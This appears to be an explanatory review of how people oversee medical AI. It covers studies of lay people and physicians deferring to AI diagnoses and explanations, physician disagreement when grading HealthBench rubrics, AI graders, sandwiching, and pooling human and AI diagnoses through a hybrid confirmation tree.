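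Lay people were also bad at telling good explanations from poor ones. Three dermatologists rated the explanations for correctness and usefulness. When the AI was right, a poor written explanation still raised lay accuracy about 9 to 12 points more than a poor heat map or a poor set of similar images did. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, warns that a persuasive explanation may increase trust without making it easier to tell correct output from incorrect.

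Advice that helps individuals on average can still harm a crowd. Suppose lay raters err independently and are each 69.7% accurate on every image without advice. A majority of 101 such raters would almost always be right, so correct advice could add almost nothing. If the AI gave a wrong diagnosis with an explanation, each rater's accuracy would fall by 21.1 points to 48.6%, and the majority would be right only 39% of the time. If it gave the wrong diagnosis alone, each rater would be 55.1% accurate and the majority would be right 85% of the time. Real crowds are less reliable than this even without advice, because some images mislead most people. Still, a crowd meant to catch an AI's errors probably does best without reading its explanations.

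### Did the physicians resist?

In the second part of the study, 153 primary care physicians diagnosed skin diseases from photographs, typing in up to three possible diagnoses for each. Their first diagnosis was right only 11.5% of the time without AI and about 33% with it. When the AI was wrong, their accuracy barely changed, whatever the format. Zewe reports in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* that incorrect AI assistance did not mislead clinicians.

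That conclusion is too strong, because the physicians had few correct answers that wrong advice could change. Each physician saw about two or three wrong AI diagnoses and, at 11.5% accuracy, would have got about 0.3 of those cases right before seeing the advice. Even if every physician had always adopted the AI's diagnosis, accuracy on those cases could have fallen by only about 11 percentage points.

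Comparing the physicians with 320 medical students who did the same task gives better evidence that expertise helps. Xu and colleagues counted people as deferential if they got no case right when the AI was wrong. After adjusting for other differences, the share of deferential people was about seven percentage points lower among physicians than among students. It was also lower among people who knew more about skin disease.

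This measure is flawed because people can miss the same cases as the AI without deferring to it. A lay person who ignored the AI and was right 70% of the time would have a 9% chance of missing both cases the AI got wrong, and one who was right 50% of the time would have a 25% chance. On the physicians' task, someone who ignored the AI and was right 11.5% of the time would have a 78% chance of missing two such cases. The lay people classed as deferential had lower initial accuracy than the rest (65.8% against 72.5%), but at least some of that difference follows from how deference was defined.

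Physicians gained the least from written explanations (17.7 points) and the most from the diagnosis alone (25.8 points), though this difference could also be due to chance. Written explanations did make physicians' confidence match their accuracy more closely, which would help anyone who pools physicians' judgments and weights them by confidence.

### Physicians who gave up correct answers

Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, studied physicians who had many more correct answers that AI advice could lead them to abandon. They recruited 46 physicians working in dermatology, most with at least four years' experience after training. Each answered sixteen written multiple-choice questions without images. After each question, the physician saw the answer from CORA, a language model system that retrieves and cites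 passages from guidelines and textbooks. The physician rated whether each passage supported CORA's answer, and could then change their own.

Physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones. When the physician was wrong at first and CORA was right (171 cases), the physician switched to the right answer 64% of the time. When the physician was right at first and CORA was wrong (48 cases), the physician gave up the right answer 35% of the time (17 cases). Both rates were well above the 34% and 20% in Berger and colleagues' ten datasets.

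CORA was wrong in 92 of the 736 decisions, and on those the physicians' accuracy fell by 18.5 points, from 52% to 34%. When CORA was right, their accuracy rose by 16 points. Lay people who read written explanations of skin photographs lost 21.1 points when the advice was wrong and gained 13.4 when it was right. The tasks were very different, so the similarity may be partly a coincidence, but the results suggest that medical training does not reliably protect people from wrong advice.

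In both studies, AI advice raised average accuracy, but a convincing justification could make a wrong answer harder to reject. Their results for physicians appear to conflict, though most of the difference probably comes from the 11.5% starting accuracy in the earlier study.

The cited passages seem to have strongly influenced physicians. Physicians kept their own right answer in only 8 of 23 cases when they judged that at least one passage supported a wrong answer from CORA, but in 23 of 25 when they judged that none did. They often failed to notice when a passage concerned the right disease or drug but did not establish the answer.

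However, Chanda and colleagues did not assign good and bad citations at random. Physicians rated the passages after seeing CORA's answer, so some may have accepted the answer first and then judged the passages more generously. The numbers are also small. The study had no group that reconsidered its answers without AI, so some of the corrections may have come from a second look at the question.

### When explanations help physicians

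A randomised experiment with radiologists gave a more favourable result. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) asked 101 American radiologists to diagnose twenty cases, each with a short description and at least one scan. One group worked without AI. The other groups saw GPT-4's single best diagnosis, its five most likely diagnoses, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. Radiologists who saw the reasoning were 12.2 points more accurate than those without AI and 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw only a diagnosis.

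Part of this benefit may have come from better diagnoses. GPT-4 was right on 80% of the cases when it produced step-by-step reasoning and on 75% when it gave a single diagnosis. Among the cases that it got right in every format or wrong in every format, the reasoning had no statistically clear benefit.

When the first diagnosis on the list of five was wrong, radiologists gave that diagnosis in 63% to 80% of cases, compared with 25% to 31% in the other two formats. This was unexpected, because doctors routinely consider several diagnoses to avoid settling on one too early, and a list might be expected to encourage doubt. The comparison is rough because the formats failed on different cases, and some radiologists would have made the same mistakes unaided. Still, developers should test an explanation format on cases where the AI is wrong before assuming that it helps people catch errors.

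### Grading written advice

Many people now ask AI medical questions, and a rater who grades the answers often has no image or test result to check them against. *People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024) reports an early experiment with 150 questions that patients had posted on HealthTap, an online service where doctors reply. A language model also answered each question, and four physicians rated 56% of its answers as high in accuracy and 44% as low.

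The researchers then showed 300 online participants a mix of doctors' answers, high-accuracy AI answers and low-accuracy AI answers. Participants rated the low-accuracy AI answers about as valid, trustworthy and complete as the doctors' answers, and many were willing to follow potentially harmful advice. They rated the high-accuracy AI answers higher than the doctors', so their ratings may have reflected accuracy slightly.

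In one part of the study, about 100 participants guessed whether a doctor or an AI had written each answer. They were right 50% of the time for doctors' answers, 53% for high-accuracy AI answers and 50% for low-accuracy ones. They were about as confident in their wrong guesses as in their correct ones.

The model is now old, so 44% is a poor guide to how often current systems make mistakes. The label "low accuracy" also covered answers of varying quality, including any that one physician called accurate and three called "maybe" accurate. The doctors' answers were short forum posts, some hurried and badly spelt, so it was not especially hard for the AI's answers to get similar ratings from lay people.

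The finding about raters is more likely to still hold than the finding about the model. Lay people who cannot check a claim must judge it by how clear and complete it seems, and newer models' wrong answers are at least as fluent as those of older models. If developers used such ratings in training, they would partly reward style. Shekar and colleagues also found that participants trusted high-accuracy AI answers more when told that a doctor had written them, and that physicians rated AI answers higher when they did not know the source. Anyone collecting ratings should therefore hide who or what wrote each answer.

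### Asking an AI for help

Grading a finished answer also leaves out the conversation that produces it. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2025) gave 1,298 people medical scenarios and asked what condition the patient might have and what to do next, such as whether to seek care. The researchers randomly assigned participants to use one of three language models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or any other source they liked.

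| | Relevant condition identified | Right course of action |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone, on average | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the same AI | under 34.5% | under 44.2% |

People who used the AI did no better than the control group, even though the models could identify the conditions when given the whole scenario. The researchers read thirty of the conversations and found that participants often gave the model incomplete or incorrect information, and that the model sometimes gave them misleading information, according to Nature Asia (2026).

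This is almost the reverse of what happened with the skin photographs, where the AI received the image directly and people followed its diagnosis too readily. Here, people had to decide what to tell the AI and what to take from its reply. If the woman with the brown patch asks about "a small brown mark" and doesn't mention that it has darkened over the summer, a sensible answer to her question may still be dangerous for her. A physician who later grades that answer against her question might give it full marks.

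All three models date from 2024, and newer ones may be better at asking for missing details. Developers would need to test a newer model with real people to find out, because Bean and colleagues found that neither exam-style benchmarks nor conversations with simulated patients predicted the failures.

### Sandwiching

In 2021, the AI safety researcher Ajeya Cotra proposed sandwiching, a way to study whether people can supervise an AI system that knows more than they do. Non-experts supervise the AI on a task, and experts then check the result. The name comes from the AI being more capable than the non-experts but less capable than the experts.

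The non-experts can use any method to get good answers from the AI, such as questioning it, asking for its reasoning or comparing several of its replies, but they may not consult the experts, who only grade the outcome. If a method works on tasks where experts can still check the answers, researchers have some reason to trust it on tasks where the AI outperforms everyone, including the experts.

Bowman and colleagues ran a simple version in 2022. Participants used an unreliable chat assistant to help them answer difficult exam questions and questions about long texts that they had little time to read. The participants did better than the assistant alone and better than people without it.

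None of the medical experiments was designed to test sandwiching, but three allow the same comparison between the AI alone and people using it, and the AI alone did better in all three. Lay people using the AI scored 75.8% on the skin photographs, while the AI scored 83.3%. Dermatology physicians scored 82.6% with CORA, which was right in 87.5% of the decisions. The gap was much larger in the randomised study of medical scenarios. Participants in the first two studies could not question the AI, which may have put them at a disadvantage, but those in the third could, and they did worst. On this evidence, a lay person's approval of a medical answer adds very little assurance that it is correct.

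Sandwiching also needs experts who are clearly better than the AI, and the physicians in these studies were not. Without help, the dermatology physicians scored 70.8% on questions where CORA scored 87.5%. If they had marked CORA's answers from their own knowledge, many of the errors they found would have been their own mistakes. For skin lesions, researchers can check the AI against biopsies instead of expert judgment. For written advice, they may need several specialists who work separately and have time to look things up.

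Even good experts can make the same mistake as non-experts if they read the same explanation. Suppose a crowd approves a wrong diagnosis from a photograph because the reasoning sounds plausible, and a dermatologist then sees the diagnosis, the reasoning and the crowd's approval. The dermatologist's check is no longer independent of the crowd's. It would be safer to show the dermatologist only the photograph and compare the diagnoses afterwards.

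### Judging before seeing the AI's answer

The skin study's lead author told Columbia DBMI that people, including physicians, deferred more to the AI when they saw its recommendation first, especially if it came with a written explanation. The statistical evidence for this is weak. In the preprint, the share of physicians who counted as deferential was 19 points higher when they saw the explained diagnosis first. Adjusting for other differences reduced the gap to 12 points (95% confidence interval −4 to 29). Among lay people, the average difference was about 8 points and could also be due to chance. Final accuracy was practically the same in both orders for both groups.

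Answering first doesn't prevent deference either. The lay people who lost 21.1 points and the physicians who abandoned 17 right answers in favor of CORA's had all given their own answers beforehand.

The stronger reason for people to answer before seeing the AI's diagnosis is that this records what they thought without it. Researchers can pool those first answers or compare them with the AI's, whatever people decide later. Once people have seen the AI's diagnosis, it is very hard to get an independent answer from them. In the skin study, people who had started with the diagnosis visible later reviewed the same images with it hidden, and their accuracy changed by only 0.2 points.

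In the 92 decisions where CORA was wrong, physicians gave the right answer 48 times before they saw its advice and only 31 times afterwards. If a hospital kept the first answers and sent every disagreement with the AI to another physician, it would review at least 17 more of these decisions than if it used only the final answers.

Using first answers would mean more reviews. Excluding cases where the physician and CORA were both wrong, first answers disagreed with CORA 219 times and final answers 98 times. CORA was right in 171 of the 219 disagreements. The extra work may be worthwhile for a possible melanoma but not for a mild rash.

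Zewe describes another use of the same order, in which people commit to a diagnosis before the AI suggests other conditions to consider. Grading written advice needs a slightly different procedure, because a rater can't easily write a full reply before grading each of the AI's. A physician could instead note the likely diagnosis, the dangers to rule out and how urgently the patient needs care before reading the AI's answer.

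## Physicians grading AI answers

After noting the likely diagnosis and the dangers, a physician still has to grade the AI's advice. A single mark out of ten would mix accuracy, safety and tone, and two physicians could give the same mark for opposite reasons. Rubric grading splits this judgment into smaller ones. Physicians write criteria for a particular conversation, each worth a number of points, and a grader marks each criterion as met or not met.

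### From criteria to a score

Suppose a woman asks a chatbot whether she should worry about a mole that has darkened over the summer. A physician might write four criteria for grading the reply.

| Criterion | Points |
|---|---|
| Advises her to have a doctor examine the mole within two weeks | +8 |
| Asks whether its size or shape has changed too | +5 |
| Explains why a changing mole can be serious | +3 |
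| States that a photograph can rule out melanoma | −9 |

The score is the points earned divided by the total positive points available, here 16. A reply earns 11 of 16, or 69%, if it recommends an examination within two weeks and explains why. If it also states that a photograph can rule out melanoma, the score drops to 2 of 16, or about 13%.

HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025, applies this method to 5,000 conversations. It drew on 262 physicians who had practised in 60 countries, and its rubrics contain 48,562 different criteria, about ten per conversation, according to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench*. Some of the conversations are synthetic, and others come from people trying to make models fail. At a minute per criterion, a physician would need about 800 hours to mark one model's answers, so another AI model normally does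 the marking.

### HealthBench Professional

By late 2026, HealthBench no longer separated the best models well. *InclusionMed* (2026), an index of medical AI tests, dropped HealthBench for that reason after running eight models on it. The index includes the successor, HealthBench Professional, which OpenAI released in April 2026 together with ChatGPT for Clinicians, a version of its chatbot for medical staff.

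The newer test has 525 cases, selected from 15,079 conversations between clinicians and AI. In about a third of the cases, physicians were deliberately looking for the models' weaknesses, and OpenAI overrepresented the hardest conversations by a factor of 3.5 (The Decoder, *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks*). Physicians scored the material at several levels, and Cruz and Rey-Blanco (2026), in *MDIA*, also mention adjudication by specialists. Adjudication can produce one agreed version of each rubric, but two graders using it may still mark the same answer differently.

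The table shows the scores at launch. It also includes the score Cruz and Rey-Blanco reported a few weeks later for MDIA, their company's system, which passes each case through several specialised AI agents.

| | Score (%) |
|---|---|
| MDIA | 62.7 |
| ChatGPT for Clinicians | 59.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 48.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 47.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 43.8 |
| Physicians | 43.7 |
| Grok 4.2 | 36.1 |

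The physicians, who had unlimited time and could search the web, scored 43.7%. A correct two-line answer can score poorly because it omits things the rubric rewards, so this score does not mean that more than half of what they wrote was wrong. The score also partly measures how much physicians differ over what a good answer should contain, since physicians wrote both the answers and the criteria.

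A grade depends heavily on the cases chosen and what the graders are asked. ChatGPT for Clinicians scored 59.0% here, but when physicians tried it on 6,924 conversations from their everyday work, they rated 99.6% of its responses safe and accurate. Everyday cases are easier than ones selected for difficulty, and an answer can be safe and accurate without covering everything on a rubric. A hospital that saw only one of these figures could easily misjudge the product.

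The choice of hard cases probably doesn't explain the models' lead over physicians. Physicians had searched for questions that models handle badly, which should have put the models at a disadvantage. The lead also appeared when physicians compared whole answers. In OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026), a separate panel of physicians reviewed 3,500 responses. They rated those of a newer model, GPT-5.5 Instant, above physicians' answers on qualities such as accuracy, completeness and communication, and found that its responses missed fewer warning signs. OpenAI designed both comparisons and sells the models, so independent replication would be useful.

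Small technical choices can change these scores by more than the gap between the leading systems. In 115 of the 525 cases, the clinician asks a follow-up question, such as asking for a table of permitted foods after a question about a diet. The standard testing software passed only the last message to the AI, while the rubric covered the whole conversation. When Cruz and Rey-Blanco passed on the full conversation, an earlier version of MDIA rose from 52.2% to 58.5%, as scored by one AI grader. MDIA's final lead over ChatGPT for Clinicians was only 3.7 points, and nobody outside OpenAI knows how much of each conversation its system received.

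### How often physicians disagree

To check the AI grader, OpenAI also had physicians mark a large set of answers. In *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, Borgohain and Mariathas (2026) analysed these marks to find the sources of disagreement among the physicians. The data contain 60,896 judgments by 186 physicians on 29,511 cases, where a case is one criterion applied to one response. The physicians judged the criterion met 77.0% of the time and disagreed with each other on 22.5% of cases.

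That disagreement rate makes the physicians seem more consistent than they were, because most responses met most criteria. Two graders who each randomly marked 77% of cases as met would disagree on 35% of them. Relative to that baseline, the physicians' agreement has a kappa of about 0.36, well below the figures for dermatologists and crowds who looked for simple features in skin images.

The 34 criteria in this dataset were also a favourable selection, because they are HealthBench's "consensus" criteria, which The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark* describes as highly validated. Physicians may well disagree more often about the thousands of ordinary criteria.

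### Strict physicians explain very little

Physicians could disagree because some are stricter than others, because some criteria are harder to meet, or because of something particular to each case. Borgohain and Mariathas counted every "met" as 1 and every "not met" as 0, then estimated how much of the variation in marks was explained by who gave the mark and how much by which criterion it concerned.

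| Source of variation in the marks | Share |
|---|---|
| Physician | 2.4% |
| Criterion | 15.8% |
| Everything else | 81.8% |

The first row implies that a moderately lenient physician (one standard deviation above average) marks a criterion as met about seven percentage points more often than the average physician does. The equivalent figure for an easy criterion is about seventeen points.

Removing strict or lenient physicians would therefore achieve little. When Borgohain and Mariathas dropped the votes of seven physicians with outlying marks, the disagreement rate changed by 0.06 percentage points. Removing seven of 186 physicians could not have changed the rate much, but the 2.4% figure supports the same conclusion. If every physician had been equally strict on average, the rate would have fallen by less than one point, to between 21% and 22%. Developers would probably gain little from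 paying to find and retrain harsh graders.

The criterion being graded affects the marks physicians give more than how often they disagree. For example, most responses may meet one criterion and few may meet another, while physicians agree equally well on both. Differences between criteria explained only about 4% to 7% of the variation in whether physicians disagreed. Criteria that asked for a value judgment, such as whether a response was "appropriate", divided physicians slightly more than factual ones.

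Only part of the remaining 81.8% reflects disagreement. Borgohain and Mariathas attribute it to physicians reacting differently to particular cases and to the same physician marking differently from day to day. But their model has no term for the quality of the response, so the difference between a good answer that both physicians pass and a bad one that both fail also adds to the remainder. If two marks on the same case differ 22.5% of the time, disagreement accounts for roughly 60 of the 81.8 points. The other 22 or so reflect differences between responses that physicians agree about.

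No physician marked the same case twice, so nobody knows how much of those 60 points a physician would reproduce on a second reading. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study of breast biopsies in which pathologists who re-examined borderline samples repeated their own diagnosis only 53% of the time. If physicians are similarly inconsistent when they grade AI answers, some of their disagreement is close to random. Averaging more marks would remove that part, but not stable differences of opinion about what patients need.

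It was also very hard to predict which cases physicians would disagree on. A model that used simple features, such as the length of the response and the wording of the criterion, had an AUC of 0.58, where 0.5 is chance. Models that used a numerical summary of the full text did no better than chance. No two medical specialties differed reliably in how often their cases caused disagreement. Physicians didn't appear to agree more on cases in their own field either, but this test was weak because the researchers had to guess each physician's specialty from the cases they had marked. A developer therefore can't reserve extra graders for the difficult cases in advance, and has to wait until two physicians have marked a case to learn whether it needs a third.

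### Missing context and medical ambiguity

Missing information was one of the few things clearly associated with disagreement. In a separate exercise, physicians labelled some of the HealthBench conversations by the kind of uncertainty they contained. Uncertainty is reducible if another question could settle it, for example when a patient doesn't mention their age or how long they have had a symptom. It is irreducible if medicine has no clear answer.

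| Uncertainty in the conversation | Cases | Physicians disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2,730 | 13.2% |
| Irreducible only | 2,376 | 13.4% |
| At least some reducible | 3,420 | 28.0% |

The odds that physicians disagreed were 0.39 for conversations with reducible uncertainty (missing information) and 0.15 for those with none, a ratio of about 2.55 (95% confidence interval 2.13 to 3.06). Genuine medical ambiguity barely changed the odds, multiplying them by 1.01. A different set of labels gave a similar result. Physicians disagreed on 35.3% of cases where the conversation lacked enough context and 25.8% where it had enough.

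When the woman asks only about "a small brown mark", one physician may picture a harmless freckle and grade a reassuring reply as adequate, while another may picture a melanoma and fail the same reply. If the conversation gave her age and said that the mark had changed colour, their grades would probably match more often.

The result for medical ambiguity probably covers only HealthBench's criteria on hedging, meaning how well a response expresses uncertainty. Across the three rows of the table, physicians disagreed on 19.2% of cases, exactly the rate that Borgohain and Mariathas report for those criteria. The study therefore gives no reason to expect agreement on ambiguous diagnoses, because physicians can agree that an answer should admit doubt about a borderline mole and still disagree about whether to remove it.

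No one added the missing details and asked physicians to grade again. Conversations with missing information may differ in other ways, and the labels explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement. Still, completing a scenario is a sensible first step for test writers because it costs much less than hiring more physicians. A developer also needs some incomplete conversations, because real patients leave things out and a good system should ask about them. The developer could state in the criterion for those conversations exactly which question the response must contain.

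### When only two physicians mark a case

Physicians disagreed on 25.8% of cases when applying criteria on emergency referrals, a rate exceeded only by the 30.0% for criteria on seeking context. An unnecessary trip to an emergency department wastes a patient's evening and some money, while a missed emergency can kill, so a developer would especially want to understand the disagreements about referrals.

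Exactly two physicians graded 94.1% of the cases, so almost every disagreement was a one-to-one tie. A tie can't show whether most physicians would agree with the one who wanted an ambulance. Majority and quorum rules are therefore of little use here, and the choice of a rule for emergencies has to rest on the harm each kind of error would do.

Two graders also miss many disputes. If physicians as a whole are evenly divided about a case, two of them will still agree half the time. If, as an extreme example, physicians were evenly divided about some cases and unanimous about the rest, a disagreement rate of 22.5% would mean that 45% of cases were disputed, and the two graders would agree on half of those. On a case where 80% of physicians would say "met", two graders will disagree 32% of the time, and 4% of the time both will give the minority's answer.

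Adding a third physician whenever the first two disagreed would have required about 6,600 more judgments, an increase of 11%. That seems like little extra work for a majority on every case, although a two-to-one vote is weak evidence and would not reveal disputes hidden where the first two physicians happened to agree. Developers should also record the split, because keeping only one mark makes a model that agreed with half of the physicians look either right or wrong. In the melanoma rubric, for example, a reply that advises seeing a doctor "soon" scores 69% if the grader accepts "soon" as meaning within two weeks and 19% if not.

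### AI graders compared with physicians

OpenAI's AI grader, GPT-4.1, agreed with physicians about as well as physicians agreed with each other. OpenAI measured agreement with macro F1, which averages the F1 scores for "met" and "not met", so a grader can't do well by marking everything as met. The AI grader's macro F1 was 0.709. For pairs of physicians, macro F1 ranged from 0.57 to 0.73 depending on the topic, and the overall disagreement rate implies an average of roughly 0.68.

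Matching the rate at which physicians agree with each other is a lower standard than it may seem. In the earlier example, where 80% of physicians would say "met", two randomly chosen physicians agree 68% of the time, but a grader that always gave the majority's answer would agree with a randomly chosen physician 80% of the time. An AI that only matches physicians' agreement with each other is a reasonable substitute for one more physician, but a panel would probably still be better. The averages also come mostly from easy cases. Borgohain and Mariathas suggest testing AI graders separately on cases that divide physicians, where mistakes are hardest to notice.

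AI graders may be more consistent than physicians without judging answers any better. Borgohain and Mariathas cite another set of medical tests in which a jury of language models had a reliability of 0.47, compared with 0.43 for clinicians. They think the models were probably just more consistent in how strictly they graded.

An AI grader's errors do more harm than an individual physician's because one AI grader usually marks every answer. When 186 physicians share the work, a lenient one affects only a small part of the results. If GPT-4.1 scores long or confident answers too highly, the error affects all of them. Length is a known problem for automated grading, and HealthBench Professional adjusts its scores for it.

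Cruz and Rey-Blanco had two AI models grade MDIA.

| | Graded by GPT-5.4 | Graded by Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier version | 61.7% | 67.7% |
| Final version | 62.7% | 65.9% |

GPT-5.4 scored the final version slightly higher than the earlier one, while Gemini scored it slightly lower. Both differences are small enough to be chance, but a developer who relied on one grader might have drawn the wrong conclusion about the update. MDIA is built on Gemini models, and language models tend to rate their own output more highly, which may explain Gemini's higher marks. Cruz and Rey-Blanco recommend using several independent graders. Graders from different companies are better than several versions of one model because they are less likely to share errors.

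### Dividing the work between physicians and lay people

In Google's Med-PaLM studies, published in 2023 and 2025, physicians rated whether a language model's medical answers were correct and whether they could cause harm, while lay people rated whether the answers were helpful. Borgohain and Mariathas note that in the later study, physicians preferred the model's answers to those of other physicians on most of the qualities they rated.

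This division is sensible because lay raters readily trust fluent answers that are wrong. But a physician can only guess whether a frightened patient will understand a reply and act on it. HealthBench leaves that judgment to physicians too, since they write the criteria for both communication and accuracy. In *InclusionMed*, the ten highest-ranked models all scored better on patient communication than on clinical decisions in HealthBench Professional. Those scores show that the models communicate in the way physicians think they should. Patients may see it differently, given that people got poor results with chatbots in the randomised study of medical scenarios.

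Med-PaLM divided grading between physicians and lay people, but the best mix of raters for training could be different. OpenAI mentions only physicians as reviewers of its models' health answers, and they had reviewed more than 700,000 answers by June 2026. A developer could test whether lay feedback adds anything by training copies of one model on different proportions of lay and physician ratings. Physicians who gave none of the training feedback would then check the copies' answers for errors, and lay people would try to use those answers.

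## Pooling human and AI diagnoses

Besides having physicians grade an AI's answers, a clinic can treat the AI as another rater and pool its diagnosis with the doctors' own. This should help most when the AI is about as accurate as the doctors and makes different mistakes.

### Combining ranked lists

In *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes*, Zöller, Berger and colleagues (2025) pooled physicians' diagnoses with those of five language models. They used 2,133 written cases from the Human Diagnosis Project, the platform that Barnett and colleagues had used, and 40,762 answers that physicians had submitted there, each a single diagnosis or a ranked list. About 59% of the physicians were residents and 37% were fully trained. The models were Claude 3 Opus, GPT-4, Gemini Pro 1.0, Llama 2 70B and Mistral Large, all released in 2023 or early 2024. Each model received the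 same case descriptions as the physicians and listed its five most likely diagnoses.

Doctors and models often name the same disease differently, so a program translated every answer into a code from SNOMED CT, a standard medical vocabulary. Most answers matched the words of an entry exactly. For the rest, the program chose the entry closest in meaning. Where both methods could be compared, they gave the same code 99.4% of the time. The answers that needed the second method were probably harder to match, so its error rate on them may be higher than 0.6%.

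Zöller and colleagues gave each diagnosis points by rank (1, ½, ⅓ and so on), as Barnett and colleagues had, but multiplied the points by the rater's weight. They learned the weights from a fifth of the cases and tested them on the rest. Every rater started with a weight of 1. After each training case, the weight of each rater that had found the correct diagnosis rose by the fraction of the group that had missed it. In a group of four, a model that alone found the diagnosis gained ¾, and no weight changed if all four found it. Each model had its own weight, but the physicians shared one because many of them had solved only a few cases.

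Suppose a physician has a weight of 1 and a model has a weight of 1.5, and both rank diseases that can enlarge the lymph nodes in the chest. The physician ranks sarcoidosis first and tuberculosis second, while the model ranks lymphoma first and sarcoidosis second. Sarcoidosis gets 1 point from the physician and 1.5 × ½ = 0.75 from the model, for a total of 1.75. Lymphoma gets 1.5 and tuberculosis ½. Sarcoidosis tops the pooled list even though the model has the larger weight and ranked lymphoma first. In this way, one physician can improve the list of a more accurate model.

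Single physicians had the correct diagnosis among their top five in 51% of cases, groups of five physicians in 78%, and single models in 46% to 66%. Four of the five models beat the average physician, and the five models together beat 85% of physicians. Adding a model improved the accuracy of both single physicians and groups. Adding either of the two best models to a group of physicians helped more than adding another physician. Even the weakest model, which was less accurate than the average physician, usually helped a little.

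Physicians also improved the models' results, and mixed groups did better than groups of only physicians or only models. Medical students pooled with models outperformed groups of physicians. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* suggests that such pooling could be most useful in regions with few doctors.

### Why a weaker rater can help

A physician who is less accurate than a model can still improve its results by finding diagnoses that it misses. When a model left the correct diagnosis off its list, a single physician named it in 30% to 38% of cases, depending on the model. The table gives rough estimates, based on the published ranges, for the model that missed the fewest diagnoses.

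| Who listed the correct diagnosis, per 100 cases | Model and one physician | Model and five physicians |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 41 | 59 |
| Only the model | 25 | 7 |
| Only the physician or group | 10 | 19 |
| Neither | 24 | 15 |

One physician gave about ten correct diagnoses that the model did not, although some of these could fall outside the top five of the pooled list. The model gave 25 correct diagnoses that the physician did not, but only seven that the group of five physicians did not.

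Physicians' and models' errors still overlapped considerably. The model and the single physician both missed the diagnosis in 24 cases out of 100, compared with about 17 if their errors had been independent. Some cases were evidently hard for everyone. But physicians and models made less similar errors than two models did, so adding a physician can help a model more than adding an equally accurate second model.

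Pooling also corrects errors more easily when the diagnosis is open-ended. Two raters who both miss sarcoidosis may name two different diseases, so neither wrong answer gains much support. When the only options are "melanoma" and "harmless", two raters who are both wrong always agree. A high rate of agreement is therefore weaker evidence of accuracy on a yes-or-no question.

The gains would probably be smaller in a clinic. The platform's editors favour instructive cases, which may exclude very easy and very difficult ones, and Zöller and colleagues regard their results as an upper bound on the likely benefit. The age of the models is a bigger limitation. The best model gained least from adding physicians. Newer models are much better, and by 2026 several scored higher than physicians on HealthBench Professional. The result therefore supports pooling physicians with models of similar ability,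 but gives little reason to expect an average physician to improve a current model's diagnoses.

A physician's vote may add least when the disease is rare. In *Human-AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (2026), help from a newer AI system improved physicians' accuracy most for diseases with an incidence below 0.001%, which they had diagnosed least accurately on their own. If several physicians each had a vote on such a disease, they could easily outvote a correct AI.

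### The hybrid confirmation tree

Pooling everyone's judgment on every case uses a lot of doctors' time. Zöller and colleagues suggest consulting another expert only when the first physician and the AI disagree. *The hybrid confirmation tree* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) tests this rule for yes-or-no decisions. A human and an AI judge each case independently. If they agree, their answer is final; otherwise, a second human decides.

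For the woman with the brown patch, the AI's 70% probability counts as a vote for melanoma if the clinic sets the AI's threshold at 50%. Her dermatologist calls the patch harmless, so the general practitioner breaks the tie and sends her for a biopsy. If the general practitioner had judged the patch first, he and the AI would have agreed, and she would have had the biopsy without seeing the dermatologist.

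Let h be the probability that each human is right and a the probability that the AI is right. If all errors are independent, the accuracy of the tree is

ha + h²(1 − a) + (1 − h)ah

The first term covers cases where the first human and the AI are both right. In the second, the AI is wrong and both humans are right. In the third, the first human is wrong and the second human correctly sides with the AI.

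With humans at 0.75 and an AI at 0.85, 10,000 cases would turn out as follows.

| First human | AI | Cases | Tree is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 6,375 | 6,375 |
| Right | Wrong | 1,125 | 844 |
| Wrong | Right | 2,125 | 1,594 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 375 | 0 |
| Total | | 10,000 | 8,813 |

The tree's accuracy is 0.881, compared with 0.844 for a majority of three such humans. The tree also requires fewer human judgments, 13,250 in total, because the second human judges only the 3,250 disputed cases. A three-human vote would need 23,750, even if the third person judged only the cases on which the first two disagreed.

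The AI alone would score 0.85, so the tree beats it by three points. This advantage shrinks as the AI improves. With humans at 0.75, the formula simplifies to 0.5625 + 0.375a, so each extra point of AI accuracy adds only 0.375 points to the tree's. When the AI reaches 0.9, the tree also scores 0.9, and beyond that the AI does better alone. With an AI at 0.95, the tree would score about three points lower than the AI alone. Even a perfect AI would bring the tree to only 0.9375, because the two humans would sometimes both be wrong and overrule it.

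The same condition determines when a majority beats its best member. The AI's odds of being right must be below the square of each human's odds, so better humans raise the limit. If each human's accuracy is 0.85, the tree beats any AI with an accuracy below about 0.97, but if it is 0.6, the tree beats only an AI below 0.69. Lay raters with an accuracy of 0.6 would therefore be poor partners for a good diagnostic AI unless the clinic first pooled many of their judgments into a more accurate vote.

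### Compared with three humans

Berger and colleagues re-analysed six datasets in which humans and an AI had judged the same cases. Two came from melanoma tests with 100 images each. In one test, 157 dermatologists judged images taken through a dermatoscope, and in the other, 145 judged images taken with ordinary cameras. The other four datasets covered deepfake videos, predictions of whether defendants would be rearrested, and two sets of geopolitical forecasts. For every case, the researchers formed pairs of humans, put the AI's judgment between them and averaged the results.

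The tree was more accurate than a majority of three humans in all six datasets. The gain was 10.4 percentage points for the dermatoscopic images, 8.5 for the ordinary photographs and 2.3 for rearrest, the smallest of the six. The tree also used 28% to 44% fewer human judgments. It was more accurate than majorities of fifteen people, too. In five of the datasets, humans' judgments were more closely correlated with one another than with the AI's, which helps explain why adding more humans could not make the majority as accurate as the tree.

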